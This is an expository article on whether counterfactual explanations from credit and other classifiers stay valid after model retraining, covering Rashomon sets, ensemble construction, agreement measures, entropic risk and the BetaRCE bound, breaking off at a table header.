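# Ensemble disagreement as a proxy for future model changes in explanation methods

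## Why an explanation can fail after the model is retrained

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input that would get the desired decision from a machine-learning model. Lenders, insurers and hospitals use such models to classify people. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed using counterfactuals to explain these decisions without exposing the model's inner workings. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 and explains that an income of £45,000 would have secured it.

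Suppose a loan applicant has £2,000 in savings, and the lender tells her that she would get the loan with £5,050 if everything else in her file stayed the same. She saves the £5,050 over the next year. Meanwhile, the lender retrains its model on newer repayment records, and the savings needed in a case like hers rise from £5,000 to £5,200. When she applies again, the new model refuses her. The figures are invented, but *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski, 2026) is motivated by the same situation.

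The base model is the model in use when the lender issues the explanation, and an update replaces it with a retrained or redesigned one. Recourse is a counterfactual explanation given to a person as advice to act on. After an update, the counterfactual is still true of the old model, which would have approved her at £5,050, but the new model may not, so the advice can fail.

A feature attribution, another kind of explanation, scores how much each input feature contributed to a prediction, such as how much low savings reduced the applicant's score. It involves no promised outcome, so it cannot fail the way recourse does, but it can still change with the model. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cites work by Bogaert and colleagues, who found that language models with similar performance but different training settings can yield substantially different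 explanations for the same input.

Models are routinely updated. Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change*, list several kinds of update: new training data, adjusted settings, a new architecture, and the removal of records that have expired or that someone has asked the lender to delete.

### Why the counterfactual sits at the edge

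Write $x_0$ for the applicant's original file, $x'$ for the counterfactual, $M$ for the base model and $y'$ for the desired decision. The standard search, in the form that Kostrzewa and colleagues give it, is

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x_0, x') + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{loss}(M(x'), y').$$

The distance $d$ is a proxy for the effort required of the person. The loss is large while the model's output still favours refusal, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much the loss counts relative to the distance.

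In the loan example only savings vary, so the minimum has a simple formula. Measure savings in thousands of pounds and let the base model's probability of approval be $p(x') = 1/(1 + e^{-k(x'-5)})$, which passes one half at £5,000; $k$ sets how steeply it climbs. Take the usual classification loss, $-\log p(x')$. Each extra thousand pounds adds 1 to the distance and takes $\lambda k(1-p)$ off the weighted loss. The search stops where the two balance:

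$$p(x') = 1 - \frac{1}{\lambda k}.$$

With $k = 2$, a weight of $\lambda = 1$ puts the counterfactual exactly on the boundary, and $\lambda = 1.05$ puts it at about £5,050, where the model's probability of approval is 0.52. A search that raises $\lambda$ only until the decision flips therefore ends just past the boundary. Many methods drop the weight and search for the nearest point that gets the desired decision, which is also at the boundary. If retraining moves the boundary up by £200, the probability of approval for an applicant at £5,050 falls from 0.52 to 0.43.

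A larger $\lambda$ would add some margin, but that margin is measured on the base model, and the objective includes no other model. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Black and colleagues showing that, for complex non-linear models, a high score alone may not make a counterfactual robust.

The same thing happens on real data. Wachter and colleagues searched for changes that would bring patients in a diabetes database to a risk score of 0.5, and the three results they print all score 0.51. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, note that optimal counterfactuals often lie close to decision boundaries, which makes them particularly unstable.

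In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) used the method of Wachter and colleagues to generate counterfactuals on HELOC, a dataset of applications for home-equity credit. They then checked the counterfactuals against changed versions of each base model. The changes fell into eight families, including new random seeds, resampled data and new architectures. On average, a counterfactual stayed valid under 52.1% of the changed models.

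Averaged over the study's four datasets, each family of model changes altered fewer than 5% of the base model's predictions on ordinary test cases. This is consistent with the earlier figure because most ordinary applicants are well away from the decision boundary, while searching for counterfactuals that require little change puts everyone in the thin strip near it, where a small shift matters. A crude baseline that moves each person to the nearest suitable training example, without considering robustness, reached 83.1% on the same data, but it required changes to applicants' files that were about twice as large.

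Wachter and colleagues recognized the problem in 2017 and suggested two solutions. A lender could freeze the model for people who have already received advice, or agree by contract to approve anyone who meets the terms within a set period. Both would protect the applicant completely without new explanation methods. But with a frozen model, the lender must keep using a model it has replaced, and with a contract, it may have to make loans it would refuse under its current model. Research on robust counterfactuals addresses cases where the lender has made neither commitment.

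### Tomorrow's model and today's alternatives

"Will the advice still hold?" can mean two things. The first is about model change: whether $x'$ will hold under the next model. The second is about model multiplicity: whether $x'$ would hold under a different, equally accurate model that the lender could have chosen today. This second question arises even if the lender never retrains the model.

The set of rival models has a name. The Rashomon set contains all models in a class $\mathcal{H}$ whose loss $L$ is within a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best model's:

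$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \{\, M' \in \mathcal{H} : L(M') \le \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} L(h) + \varepsilon \,\}.$$

The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from the film in which witnesses give clashing accounts of one event. Predictive multiplicity is the existence of similarly accurate models that give different predictions for the same individual. In symbols, for some person $x_i$,

$$\exists\, M' \in \mathcal{R}_\varepsilon : \; M'(x_i) \ne M(x_i).$$

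Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, use a toy problem of 100 points to show how much equally accurate models can disagree. Four linear classifiers each get 75 points right, the most any linear classifier can, yet any two of them disagree on 50 points and all four agree on none. In the COMPAS data, used to predict reoffending, they found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave predictions that conflicted with the best model's for over 17% of individuals. For 44% of individuals, the prediction depended on which of the nearly equally accurate models was chosen.

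Jiang and colleagues treat robustness to model change and robustness to multiplicity as separate problems, though they concede that the two are very similar. The problems differ because a model in today's Rashomon set may have no chance of being deployed, and an updated model may fall outside that set. The second case can happen when a model that looked mediocre on the old data fits the new data best, or when the lender has switched to another class of model.

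Disagreement among current models may still help predict what will change after retraining. Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, studied churn, the share of predictions that flip when one model replaces another. Churn is hard to infer from accuracy. If a model that is 91% accurate replaces one that is 90% accurate, anywhere from 1% to 19% of predictions may change. But the cases on which current near-best models disagreed often included most of those that flipped after an update. However, these cases were ordinary test points, and the finding may not carry over to counterfactuals, which tend to lie closer to the decision boundary.

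For model change the counterpart of the Rashomon set is the collection of admissible models. These are the models that a stated set of permitted changes to training could produce, with a probability distribution over them. Stępka and colleagues define them through complete retraining. If $D'$, $c'$ and $r'$ are a dataset, a training configuration and a random seed drawn from what is permitted, an admissible model is

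$$M' = \mathrm{Train}(D', c', r'), \qquad M' \sim \mathcal{M},$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the resulting distribution. The robustness of a counterfactual to model change is then the probability that it keeps the desired class:

$$R(x') = \Pr_{M' \sim \mathcal{M}}\,[\,M'(x') = y'\,].$$

The 0.52 in the loan example is the base model's own probability of approval, whereas $R(x')$ measures how often the decision would survive. $R(x')$ is undefined until we specify what $\mathcal{M}$ contains. As Stępka and colleagues point out, no counterfactual can withstand arbitrarily large changes.

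### Counterfactuals that several models accept

Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, gave an early analysis of how multiplicity affects recourse. They compared sparse counterfactuals, each of which is the closest point that the model approves, with data-supported ones. A data-supported counterfactual must also lie where real data occur, so that it resembles an applicant who might exist.

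The data-supported counterfactual can never be closer to the original applicant than the sparse one, because it must meet an extra condition in the same search. Pawelczyk and colleagues also prove that it lies at most twice as far away. The proof assumes a generative model that reproduces the data perfectly. It starts at the sparse counterfactual and steps to the nearest realistic point. Because the original applicant is also realistic, that step is no longer than the distance between the applicant and the sparse counterfactual. The proof also assumes that the model being explained approves the point where the step ends. Without that assumption, the nearest realistic approved applicant could be arbitrarily far away, so the factor of two is best read as a result about an ideal case. Pawelczyk and colleagues expect a larger gap in practice.

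They also bound the expected cost of satisfying two classifiers $f$ and $g$ at once. The bound grows with $\mathbb{E}\,|f(x) - g(x)|$, the average gap between the two scores among people whom at least one of the classifiers refuses. It does not depend directly on overall accuracy.

The evidence that data-supported counterfactuals transfer better from one model to another is experimental. The arguments above don't prove it, and one of the paper's propositions gives a condition under which sparse counterfactuals are affected less. Pawelczyk and colleagues generated counterfactuals for linear models and random forests on two credit datasets, HELOC and Give Me Some Credit, and tested them on other models of similar accuracy. The data-supported method beat both sparse methods in almost every test, but it did slightly worse on HELOC when the counterfactuals went from a random forest to linear models.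 It also required larger changes on both datasets.

The data-supported method may do better because it moves people towards applicants whom the model correctly classifies as good risks, and other accurate models tend to classify those applicants correctly too. If so, data support is an indirect way of finding agreement between models, and one might as well measure that agreement directly.

The lender does not know its future model, but it can retrain the present one many times, varying whatever it expects to vary, and treat the resulting ensemble as a sample from the admissible models. Suppose it trains twenty. At £5,050 eleven of them approve the applicant, and at £6,000 nineteen do. The lender can now tell her that approval at £5,050 is uncertain and that another £950 would make it much more likely, provided that the real update resembles the twenty. The lender can use statistics to estimate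 how well the twenty models represent the distribution they came from, but whether its next model will come from that distribution depends on what the lender does.

The word "ensemble" also has an older meaning, a set of models whose combined output is the decision. A random forest combines decision trees in this way, and a lender that cannot choose among equally good models may combine their outputs too. Jiang and colleagues describe a problem specific to joint decisions, where a counterfactual can succeed under the combined decision and still fail under some of the individual models. In the method of Kostrzewa and colleagues, the sampled models are used only to measure agreement at each point, as are the lender's twenty models. The base model decides applications today, and its successor will decide when the applicant returns with her savings.

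## Building the ensemble and measuring its agreement

To make its twenty models differ, the lender can change the random seed $r'$, the data $D'$ or the training configuration $c'$ in $M' = \mathrm{Train}(D', c', r')$. Its choice is also a guess about what will change in the update. Twenty models that differ only in their seed show what would happen if the lender ran the same code again on the same records, but not how another year of repayment records would affect the model.

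### What can vary

A neural network starts with random weights and is trained on the records in a random order. Many networks also use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. A program can fix the seeds for all of these, but results may still differ between runs. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) traces part of the variation to low-level software routines that give up exact repeatability for speed. Engineers cannot control this behaviour with a seed, but they can switch it off and lose about 15% in speed. In the experiments of *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), training without any randomness gave the same predictions every time on an ordinary processor. On a graphics processor, the weights of supposedly identical runs diverged within 100 steps, and the finished models disagreed on a significant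 share of cases.

Varying just one of these sources of randomness can change results almost as much as varying all of them. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 4,000 training runs of an image classifier in which only the starting weights varied. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.158 percentage points, compared with 0.160 when every source of randomness varied. In shorter runs, slightly changing a single starting weight made two networks disagree on 7.0–7.5% of their predictions. Training seems to amplify any small difference, so the source of the difference may hardly matter for these networks.

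Varying the data or the configuration gives more ways to build the ensemble. The table below lists constructions from Kostrzewa and Zięba, and its last column gives the future model change that each one represents.

| What varies | Construction | The update it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Same data and settings, new seed | The lender reruns its training code |
| Resampled data | Bootstrap sample of the training set | A different sample of applicants from the same population |
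| Deleted data | Random removal of 1%, 5% or 10% of records | Records expire, or people ask for deletion |
| Added data | 25% to 100% of a reserved pool of records | More applicants of the same kind arrive |
| Labels | Random flips of 1%, 5% or 10% of outcomes | The lender revises recorded outcomes |
| Training settings | Other optimisers, learning rates and weight penalties | An engineer retunes the training |
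| Architecture | Other network widths and depths | The lender moves to a larger or smaller network |

Several of these constructions assume that changes to the data are unrelated to what the records contain, which is often wrong. People who ask a lender to delete their data may differ from those who don't. A lender also learns whether someone repays only if it lent to them, so its new records are not a random sample of applicants.

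The size of the change matters as well as its kind. A bootstrap sample draws $n$ records with replacement from the $n$ available, so it leaves out about 37% of them and repeats others. This sounds drastic next to the arrival of a few new records, and a small calculation shows how drastic. Suppose the savings threshold were just an average over $n$ past records, each with variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of the threshold's movement would then be

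$$\underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}}_{\text{bootstrap}} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{m}{n+m}}_{\text{add } m \text{ new records}} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}}_{\text{replace all } n \text{ records}}$$

If the lender adds 10% more records, the threshold typically moves 0.3 times as far as it does across a bootstrap ensemble. If the lender instead replaces the old records with an equal number of new ones, the threshold typically moves about 1.4 times as far. The same ensemble therefore overestimates the movement in the first case and underestimates it in the second, even when the population of applicants stays the same. These figures are for a threshold that is an average, but the ordering should also hold for a neural network.

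Kostrzewa and colleagues test both situations. They measure agreement with 40 bootstrap models, then check the resulting counterfactuals against two sets of 30 models. The first set is trained on the old data plus a sample of new records, and the second on new records alone. They expect the check against the second set to be harder, as the calculation suggests.

An ensemble can also mix several kinds of variation or keep them separate. Stępka and colleagues build separate ensembles for seeds, for bootstrap samples and for architectures of three to five layers with 64 to 256 units each. In seven of their eight families, Kostrzewa and Zięba reuse the base model's seed so that differences in starting weights do not obscure the effect of the change they are studying. This isolates the change but makes the forecast less realistic, since a lender that retrains from scratch on new data will normally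 start from new weights too. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends the opposite, randomising as many sources of variation as possible, most simply by not setting seeds. That advice is meant for estimating how well a learning method performs, but it also suits a lender that does not control its seeds.

### Starting weights, data order and dropout, one at a time

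If all sources of randomness had the same effect, the lender could use whichever was easiest to vary. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues tested whether the effects differ in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained four pools of 100 models, varying only the starting weights in the first, only the order of the training data in the second, only the dropout pattern in the third, and all three in the fourth. They repeated this for each combination of five datasets and four batch sizes (the number of records a network processes before each adjustment of its weights), for a total of 8,000 models.

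Three of the datasets are tabular: ISOLET has 617 acoustic measurements of spoken letters, Optical has handwritten digits reduced to 64 numbers, and Waveform has 21 features of artificial signals. The model for these is a plain network with two hidden layers. The other two datasets, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, consist of small pictures, and the model for them is ResNet-20, a network designed for images.

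They then kept an empirical Rashomon set from each pool, consisting of the models whose test accuracy was within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best model's. They tried ten tolerances between 0.1 and 3 percentage points. The set is "empirical" because it includes only models that the training runs produced, while the full Rashomon set may include many others.

The table gives the standard deviation of test accuracy within each pool, in percentage points, for batches of 32.

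| What varied | ISOLET | Optical | Waveform | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Data order | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Dropout | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| All three | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Average accuracy hardly depended on the source. On ISOLET it was between 86.2% and 86.4% in all four pools. But on the tabular data, new starting weights made accuracy vary more, which made the empirical Rashomon sets smaller in most settings. A wider spread puts the best model further above the average, so fewer models fall within the tolerance. If accuracies follow a bell curve, the best of 100 models lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. On ISOLET that is 4 points when the starting weights vary, and roughly 26 models are then within 3 points of the best. With dropout alone it is only 2.3 points,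 and about 79 models are within the same tolerance. These counts are estimates from the table, but they match the direction of the results.

Apicella and colleagues measured ambiguity, the share of test cases on which at least two models in a set of good models predict different classes. On the tabular data, smaller sets usually had higher ambiguity. Varying the starting weights produced the highest ambiguity, while varying data order and dropout produced larger sets with less of it. Adding a model to a set can never lower its ambiguity, so the difference in size favored the opposite result, which makes this one more convincing. The pools in which everything varied behaved much like those in which only the starting weights varied.

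The results were less clear for the image datasets. Ambiguity reached about 50% on CIFAR-10 and typically stayed below 20% on Fashion-MNIST, with little difference between sources. This fits the earlier finding that image networks amplify any small disturbance.

Ambiguity counts a case if even one model disagrees, so two retrained models will disagree on far fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 pictures, even though ambiguity there is 50%. If only 1% of retrained models would disagree on a given case, a set of 100 still has a 63% chance of including at least one of them. Apicella and colleagues also computed the share of model pairs that disagree on each test case. On several datasets, most cases were stable and a small group accounted for most of the disagreement, but on the two picture datasets the disagreement was spread more widely.

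They then tested whether models that make the same prediction also have similar feature attributions. For each pair of models that predicted the same class for the same input, they measured top-$k$ overlap, the fraction of the $k$ most important features that the two attributions share. They set $k$ at 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of the features and used four attribution methods. On the tabular data, overlap was generally lowest between models with different starting weights and higher between models that differed in data order or dropout. On the image data the gap was smaller, and changing the accuracy tolerance made almost no difference.

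Apicella and colleagues suggest that chance agreement may explain part of the contrast, since the top 10% of a CIFAR-10 picture is about 307 numbers while the top 10% of Waveform is about two features. That explanation seems weak, because two random selections of a tenth of the features share a tenth of their members on average, however many features there are. The number of features affects the noise instead, since with two selected features the overlap can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers also note that they used one type of network for tables and another for pictures, so they cannot tell whether the data or the network produced the difference.

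For a lender with tabular data, an ensemble with fixed starting weights will probably overstate agreement if the real update starts from new ones. Varying the starting weights would overstate disagreement if the lender instead continues training from its current weights. The study checked only ordinary test cases, so this may not hold for counterfactuals.

### Which models to keep, and how to weight them

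Once the models are trained, the lender has to decide whether to include all of them when measuring agreement. Kostrzewa and Zięba test their counterfactuals on every changed model they trained. They report accuracy but don't use it to filter the models, although doing so seems natural because nobody would deploy a model that performs badly.

*Observational Multiplicity* (2025) helps explain why one might do so. It distinguishes models that perform alike from models that come from the same training process. One can often easily construct a model that matches the base model on everyone except one person. That model would pass any accuracy filter, although no ordinary training run would produce it. The lender's usual procedure may also produce a model that the filter would remove.

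For recourse, the process matters more, because the lender's process will produce the next model. If the lender deploys a new model only when it is more accurate than the old one on recent data, each model in the ensemble should have to pass the same check. A filter that the lender won't apply removes models that disagree with the rest and makes agreement look higher.

Tight accuracy filters also select models partly by luck. Waveform's test set has 1,000 cases. If two models disagree on 100 of them, the difference in their accuracies has a standard error of up to about one percentage point, so a tolerance of 0.1 or 0.5 points can't reliably separate better models from luckier ones.

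Retraining is not the only way to obtain a set of models. A Bayesian starts with a prior distribution over the model's weights $w$ and updates it with the data:

$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\, p(w).$$

Each draw from this posterior distribution is a model that is plausible given the data, so a lender could sample twenty weight vectors and use them as its ensemble. The exact posterior is infeasible to compute for large networks, so practitioners approximate it. Dropout and small random changes to trained weights, for example, produce varied models with little computation and no retraining.

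The posterior describes what the present data leave undetermined about the weights of one kind of model. In the earlier averaging example, with a weak prior, its variance is $\sigma^2/n$, the same as for the bootstrap. It is therefore also too wide for a lender that adds a few records and too narrow for one that replaces them all, and it does not cover a new architecture. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) takes a Bayesian-inspired approach that does not start from a retrained ensemble. It favours counterfactuals that resemble real data and derives a bound on their validity for a given magnitude of model change, though the lender still has to specify how large a change to expect. In its motivating example, the counterfactual comes from a model trained on 70% of the data and keeps a probability well above the required threshold after the model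 changes.

Weighting raises the same difficulty. Stępka and colleagues draw settings uniformly from the permitted range, Kostrzewa and colleagues average over a uniform draw of models, and Kostrzewa and Zięba give the 25 changed models in each family equal weight. Equal weights are reasonable in an experiment when nobody knows the real frequencies, but they do not describe the frequencies at any particular lender.

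Suppose a counterfactual survives 99% of new seeds, 90% of bootstrap retrainings and 70% of architecture changes. Its overall robustness depends on how these three rates are weighted, even with the same counterfactual and the same trained models. With equal weights, it is 86%. A lender that almost always refreshes its data and keeps the architecture might use weights of 10%, 85% and 5%, which give 90%. A lender that has already decided to replace the architecture would put all the weight on the third rate, which gives 70%.

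"Uniform" can mean more than one sampling rule. Kostrzewa and Zięba use five learning rates with one of their optimisers, running from 0.00025 to 0.004, each double the one before. A uniform choice among those five would exceed 0.002 one time in five, but a uniform draw from the whole range would exceed it more than half the time. An institution that wants a forecast would do better to look up how it has changed its own model in the past and weight the ensemble accordingly.

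### Five models at three points

Suppose now that the lender has settled on $K$ models. Write $p_k$ for the probability that model $k$ assigns to approval at a proposed counterfactual, and let each model approve when $p_k$ is at least one half. Four simple summaries are the vote share $v$, the mean probability $\bar p$, the variance $s^2$ and the worst member's probability:

$$v = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[p_k \ge \tfrac12], \qquad \bar p = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k - \bar p)^2, \qquad p_{\min} = \min_k p_k.$$

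For example, an ensemble of five models might evaluate three candidate counterfactuals, A, B and C. At A the models give probabilities of 0.51, 0.52, 0.53, 0.54 and 0.55. At B four models give 0.95 and the fifth gives 0.40. At C all five give 0.70.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Mean probability | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Variance | 0.0002 | 0.0484 | 0 |
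| Worst member's probability | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Entropic risk, $\theta = 1$ | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Entropic risk, $\theta = 10$ | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

The last two rows use a measure defined below, for which lower is better. No point wins on every row.

Vote share is the most direct estimate of $R(x')$, the robustness to model change, because $R(x')$ is a vote share over all admissible models. Stępka and colleagues therefore count votes. But a vote doesn't show how close the decision was. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, criticise measures built on hard yes-or-no labels for this reason. Their score for flagging doubtful predictions combines the ensemble's margin with how much each model's output varies under small changes to the input. With only five models, votes are also too coarse to separate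 points A and C, which both get five out of five.

Whether A deserves less trust than C depends on how the model could change. The five probabilities at A are close together, and their mean is about two standard deviations above one half, so a sixth model from the same source would probably approve as well. But if the real update lowers every model's probability by 0.06, all five at A switch to refusal, while a drop of 0.20 would not change the decisions at C. The distance of the probabilities from one half gives some protection against a shift that moves all the models together, which an ensemble of similar models is likely to miss.

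Mean probability rewards that margin, but it lets confident models outvote a sceptic. At B it is 0.84 even though one model in five refuses. The mean does limit the number of refusals. Refusing models contribute less than one half each and approving models at most 1, so whenever at least one model refuses,

$$\bar p < v + \frac{1-v}{2}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad v > 2\bar p - 1.$$

Kostrzewa and colleagues describe their robustness setting $\gamma$ in some places as the minimum fraction of models that agree and in others as the minimum mean probability, which is what their formulas use. These can differ, since a mean of 0.9 guarantees only that more than 80% of the models approve, and a mean of 0.7 only that more than 40% do. The two would match, on average, only if each model approved applicants at random with probability $p_k$ instead of approving every applicant whose probability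 is above one half.

Variance measures how much the answer depends on which model one happens to get. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) applies it to predictions that change with the random seed and shows that they are stable when their variance is small enough. By Chebyshev's inequality, if predictions at a point have variance $\sigma^2$ across seeds, two independent seeds give predictions that differ by $\epsilon$ or more with probability at most $2\sigma^2/\epsilon^2$. With a standard deviation of 0.02, a gap of 0.1 or more occurs at most 8% of the time. The paper also shows that bagging, which averages models fitted to resampled data, can make any bounded regression algorithm stable in this sense.

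A stable answer can still be unfavourable. If five models all give a 0.30 probability of approval, their variance is zero, but they all predict refusal. Variance is therefore useful only alongside the mean, and a score that combines the two can still mislead. Take the mean minus the standard deviation, which is 0.70 at C because all five models give 0.70. If one model's probability rises to 1, the mean rises to 0.76 and the standard deviation to 0.12, so the score falls to 0.64 even though the counterfactual has become safer.

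The worst member's probability avoids this problem: it ranks C first and A ahead of B. However, one badly trained network can rule out every counterfactual that requires only small changes to the input, so the choice of accuracy filter matters a great deal. Adding models can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a value from five models is not comparable with a value from fifty.

Some ensembles abstain when their members disagree too much. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) tested this approach. For each tabular dataset, the researchers trained 500 models that differed in their starting weights or in one omitted record, and drew 24 ensembles at each of four sizes from five to twenty models. Across the 276 possible pairs of ensembles, they found no contradictory predictions on the test set. In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found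 that as few as five models with an option to abstain substantially reduced predictive multiplicity. A lender could likewise withhold a counterfactual when its ensemble disagrees about it, but the applicant would then get no advice.

Models can also agree and all be wrong, as Banerjee and colleagues stress. An applicant who only wants approval may not mind the mistake, but future models may not repeat it. If all the models approve people like her only because the training data contain few such cases, new repayment records could shift every future model toward rejecting them.

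### Entropic risk

Between the average, which can hide a refusal, and the worst case, which considers nothing else, there is a continuous scale. Noorani, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Model Ensembles Using Entropic Risk Measures*, borrow a measure from mathematical finance to move along it. Let $\ell_k = 1 - p_k$ be the loss of model $k$, which is small when the model is confident of approval. The entropic risk is

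$$\rho_\theta = \frac{1}{\theta}\log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\theta \ell_k}\right), \qquad \theta > 0.$$

The exponential magnifies large losses before the averaging, and the logarithm brings the result back to the original scale. The parameter $\theta$ sets how strong the magnification is. For small $\theta$, expanding the formula gives

$$\rho_\theta \approx \bar\ell + \frac{\theta}{2}\, s^2,$$

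so the risk approaches the mean loss $\bar\ell$ as $\theta$ goes to zero, and the first correction is a penalty on variance. For large $\theta$ the biggest term dominates the sum. That term contributes at least $e^{\theta \ell_{\max}}/K$ to the average, and the average cannot exceed $e^{\theta \ell_{\max}}$, so

$$\ell_{\max} - \frac{\log K}{\theta} \;\le\; \rho_\theta \;\le\; \ell_{\max}.$$

As $\theta$ grows, the entropic risk approaches the loss of the worst model. Noorani and colleagues prove this limit for general sets of models and use it to connect their method with worst-case methods. Unlike the score that subtracts the standard deviation, entropic risk never gets worse when a model becomes more favourable.

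At point B with $\theta = 10$, each of the four approving models contributes $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ to the sum and the refusing one contributes $e^{6} \approx 403$, which is 98% of the total. The average is about 82, and dividing its logarithm, 4.41, by $\theta$ gives a risk of 0.44. At C every loss is 0.30, so the risk is 0.30 for any $\theta$. C therefore has the lower risk, although B has the lower average loss.

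The preference depends on $\theta$, however. Below about 4.3, entropic risk ranks B ahead of C. Above about 12.5, it ranks even A ahead of B, because the one refusal then outweighs A's thin margin. The right value of $\theta$ reflects how much extra effort the lender or the applicant would accept to satisfy the least favourable model, which statistics about the five models can't determine.

Noorani and colleagues work through a simple case. Suppose the ensemble's probabilities are spread evenly within 0.1 of the base model's, and the lender requires a risk below 0.3. With a tiny $\theta$, the base model's probability must exceed 0.70. At $\theta = 10$ it must exceed about 0.716, and in the worst-case limit 0.80. So when the models differ little, even a fairly large $\theta$ can give a threshold close to the one based on the average.

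Their experiments use ensembles of 20 networks. They trained each network after leaving out a different random set of records, 1,000 of the 7,844 in HELOC and 100 of the 670 in German Credit, another loan dataset. They treat the ensemble as a known group of models whose approval the applicant needs, not as a stand-in for future models. For each rejected applicant, they find a counterfactual for one randomly chosen network, then move it in small steps until the risk falls below a limit $\tau$.

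On HELOC, counterfactuals without a risk limit had an average vote share of about 0.76 at a distance of 0.89. A limit of 0.1 with $\theta = 0.1$, which is close to a limit on the mean loss, raised the vote share to 0.97 and the distance to 1.38. On German Credit, with $\theta = 10$ and a limit of 0.3, all 20 models approved every counterfactual that met the limit, but the average distance was 3.46, about three times the distance without a limit.

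These results show the role of $\theta$ less clearly than the role of $\tau$. On HELOC, a limit of 0.5 with $\theta = 10$ gives a vote share of 0.95 at a distance of 1.37, slightly worse than the near-average version at almost the same distance. On German Credit, the two versions reach the same vote share of 0.77 at distances of 1.71 and 1.73. Controlling the mean loss seems to produce a high vote share about as well as using a large $\theta$. However, a large $\theta$ is meant to protect against the worst model, and an average vote share is a poor test of that. The averages also leave out people for whom the search never met the limit.

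Noorani and colleagues report a vote share of 0.97 on HELOC for 20 models, $\theta = 10$ and a risk below 0.1, but under the definition it should be exactly 1. By the inequality above, the worst loss is at most 0.30 above the risk, so every model's probability of approval, $m$, must be above 0.60. Their formula for a finite ensemble also has $1 - \theta m$ in the exponent, where the definition requires $\theta(1 - m)$. Their code may therefore have computed something slightly different, so the exact values deserve less weight than the general trade-off between agreement and distance.

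The votes come from the same 20 networks that guided the search, so a vote share of 0.97 shows that the search succeeded on those networks. Another network, trained in the same way but not used in the search, could be less likely to vote the same way.

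## What a count of agreeing models guarantees

In the loan example, nineteen of the lender's twenty models approved the applicant at £6,000. Next year the lender will use a new model to assess her. If it comes from the same source as the twenty, the count is evidence of how likely it is to approve her. BetaRCE, by Stępka and colleagues, turns the count into a lower bound on that probability and searches for a counterfactual whose bound is high enough. It uses only the models' yes-or-no decisions, so it works with any kind of classifier.

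### From votes to a lower bound

Stępka and colleagues call a counterfactual $\delta$-robust if its robustness to model change, $R(x')$, is at least $\delta$. The lender has to estimate $R(x')$ from a sample of $k$ admissible models. Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2025) prove in *Probabilistically Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* that computing robustness is NP-hard when an update alters a network's parameters, even if the possible updates are simple to describe. This practically rules out an exact method that scales to large networks. They too use a probabilistic estimate.

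Each vote is like the toss of a coin that lands on approval with unknown probability $r = R(x')$. BetaRCE describes the uncertainty about $r$ with a Beta distribution, whose density is

$$f(r) \propto r^{a-1}(1-r)^{b-1}.$$

If $z$ of the $k$ models approve, the probability of those votes is proportional to $r^z(1-r)^{k-z}$. Multiplying this by the Beta prior gives another Beta distribution, with parameters $a+z$ and $b+k-z$. BetaRCE starts with $a=b=1/2$, which is the Jeffreys prior, a common default for yes-or-no data. Its density is highest near 0 and 1.

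A counterfactual is $(\delta, \alpha)$-robust if, after the votes, the probability that $r$ exceeds $\delta$ is greater than $\alpha$. To check this, BetaRCE finds the value of $r$ that has only $1-\alpha$ of the distribution below it and compares that value with $\delta$:

$$F^{-1}_{\mathrm{Beta}(a+z,\; b+k-z)}(1-\alpha) \ge \delta.$$

For the applicant at £6,000, the distribution after nineteen approvals and one refusal is Beta(19.5, 1.5). 5% of it lies below 0.82, so the lender can be 95% confident that at least 82% of admissible models would approve her. At £5,050, where eleven of the twenty models approve, the lower bound is only 37%.

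Stępka and colleagues used 32 models in their main experiments, with a 95% lower bound. The table shows what each count of approvals implies about $r$. Its last column, which uses no prior, gives the lowest $r$ that would still produce at least that many approvals 5% of the time.

| Approvals out of 32 | Mean of the Beta distribution | 95% lower bound, Jeffreys prior | 95% lower bound, no prior |
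|---|---|---|---|
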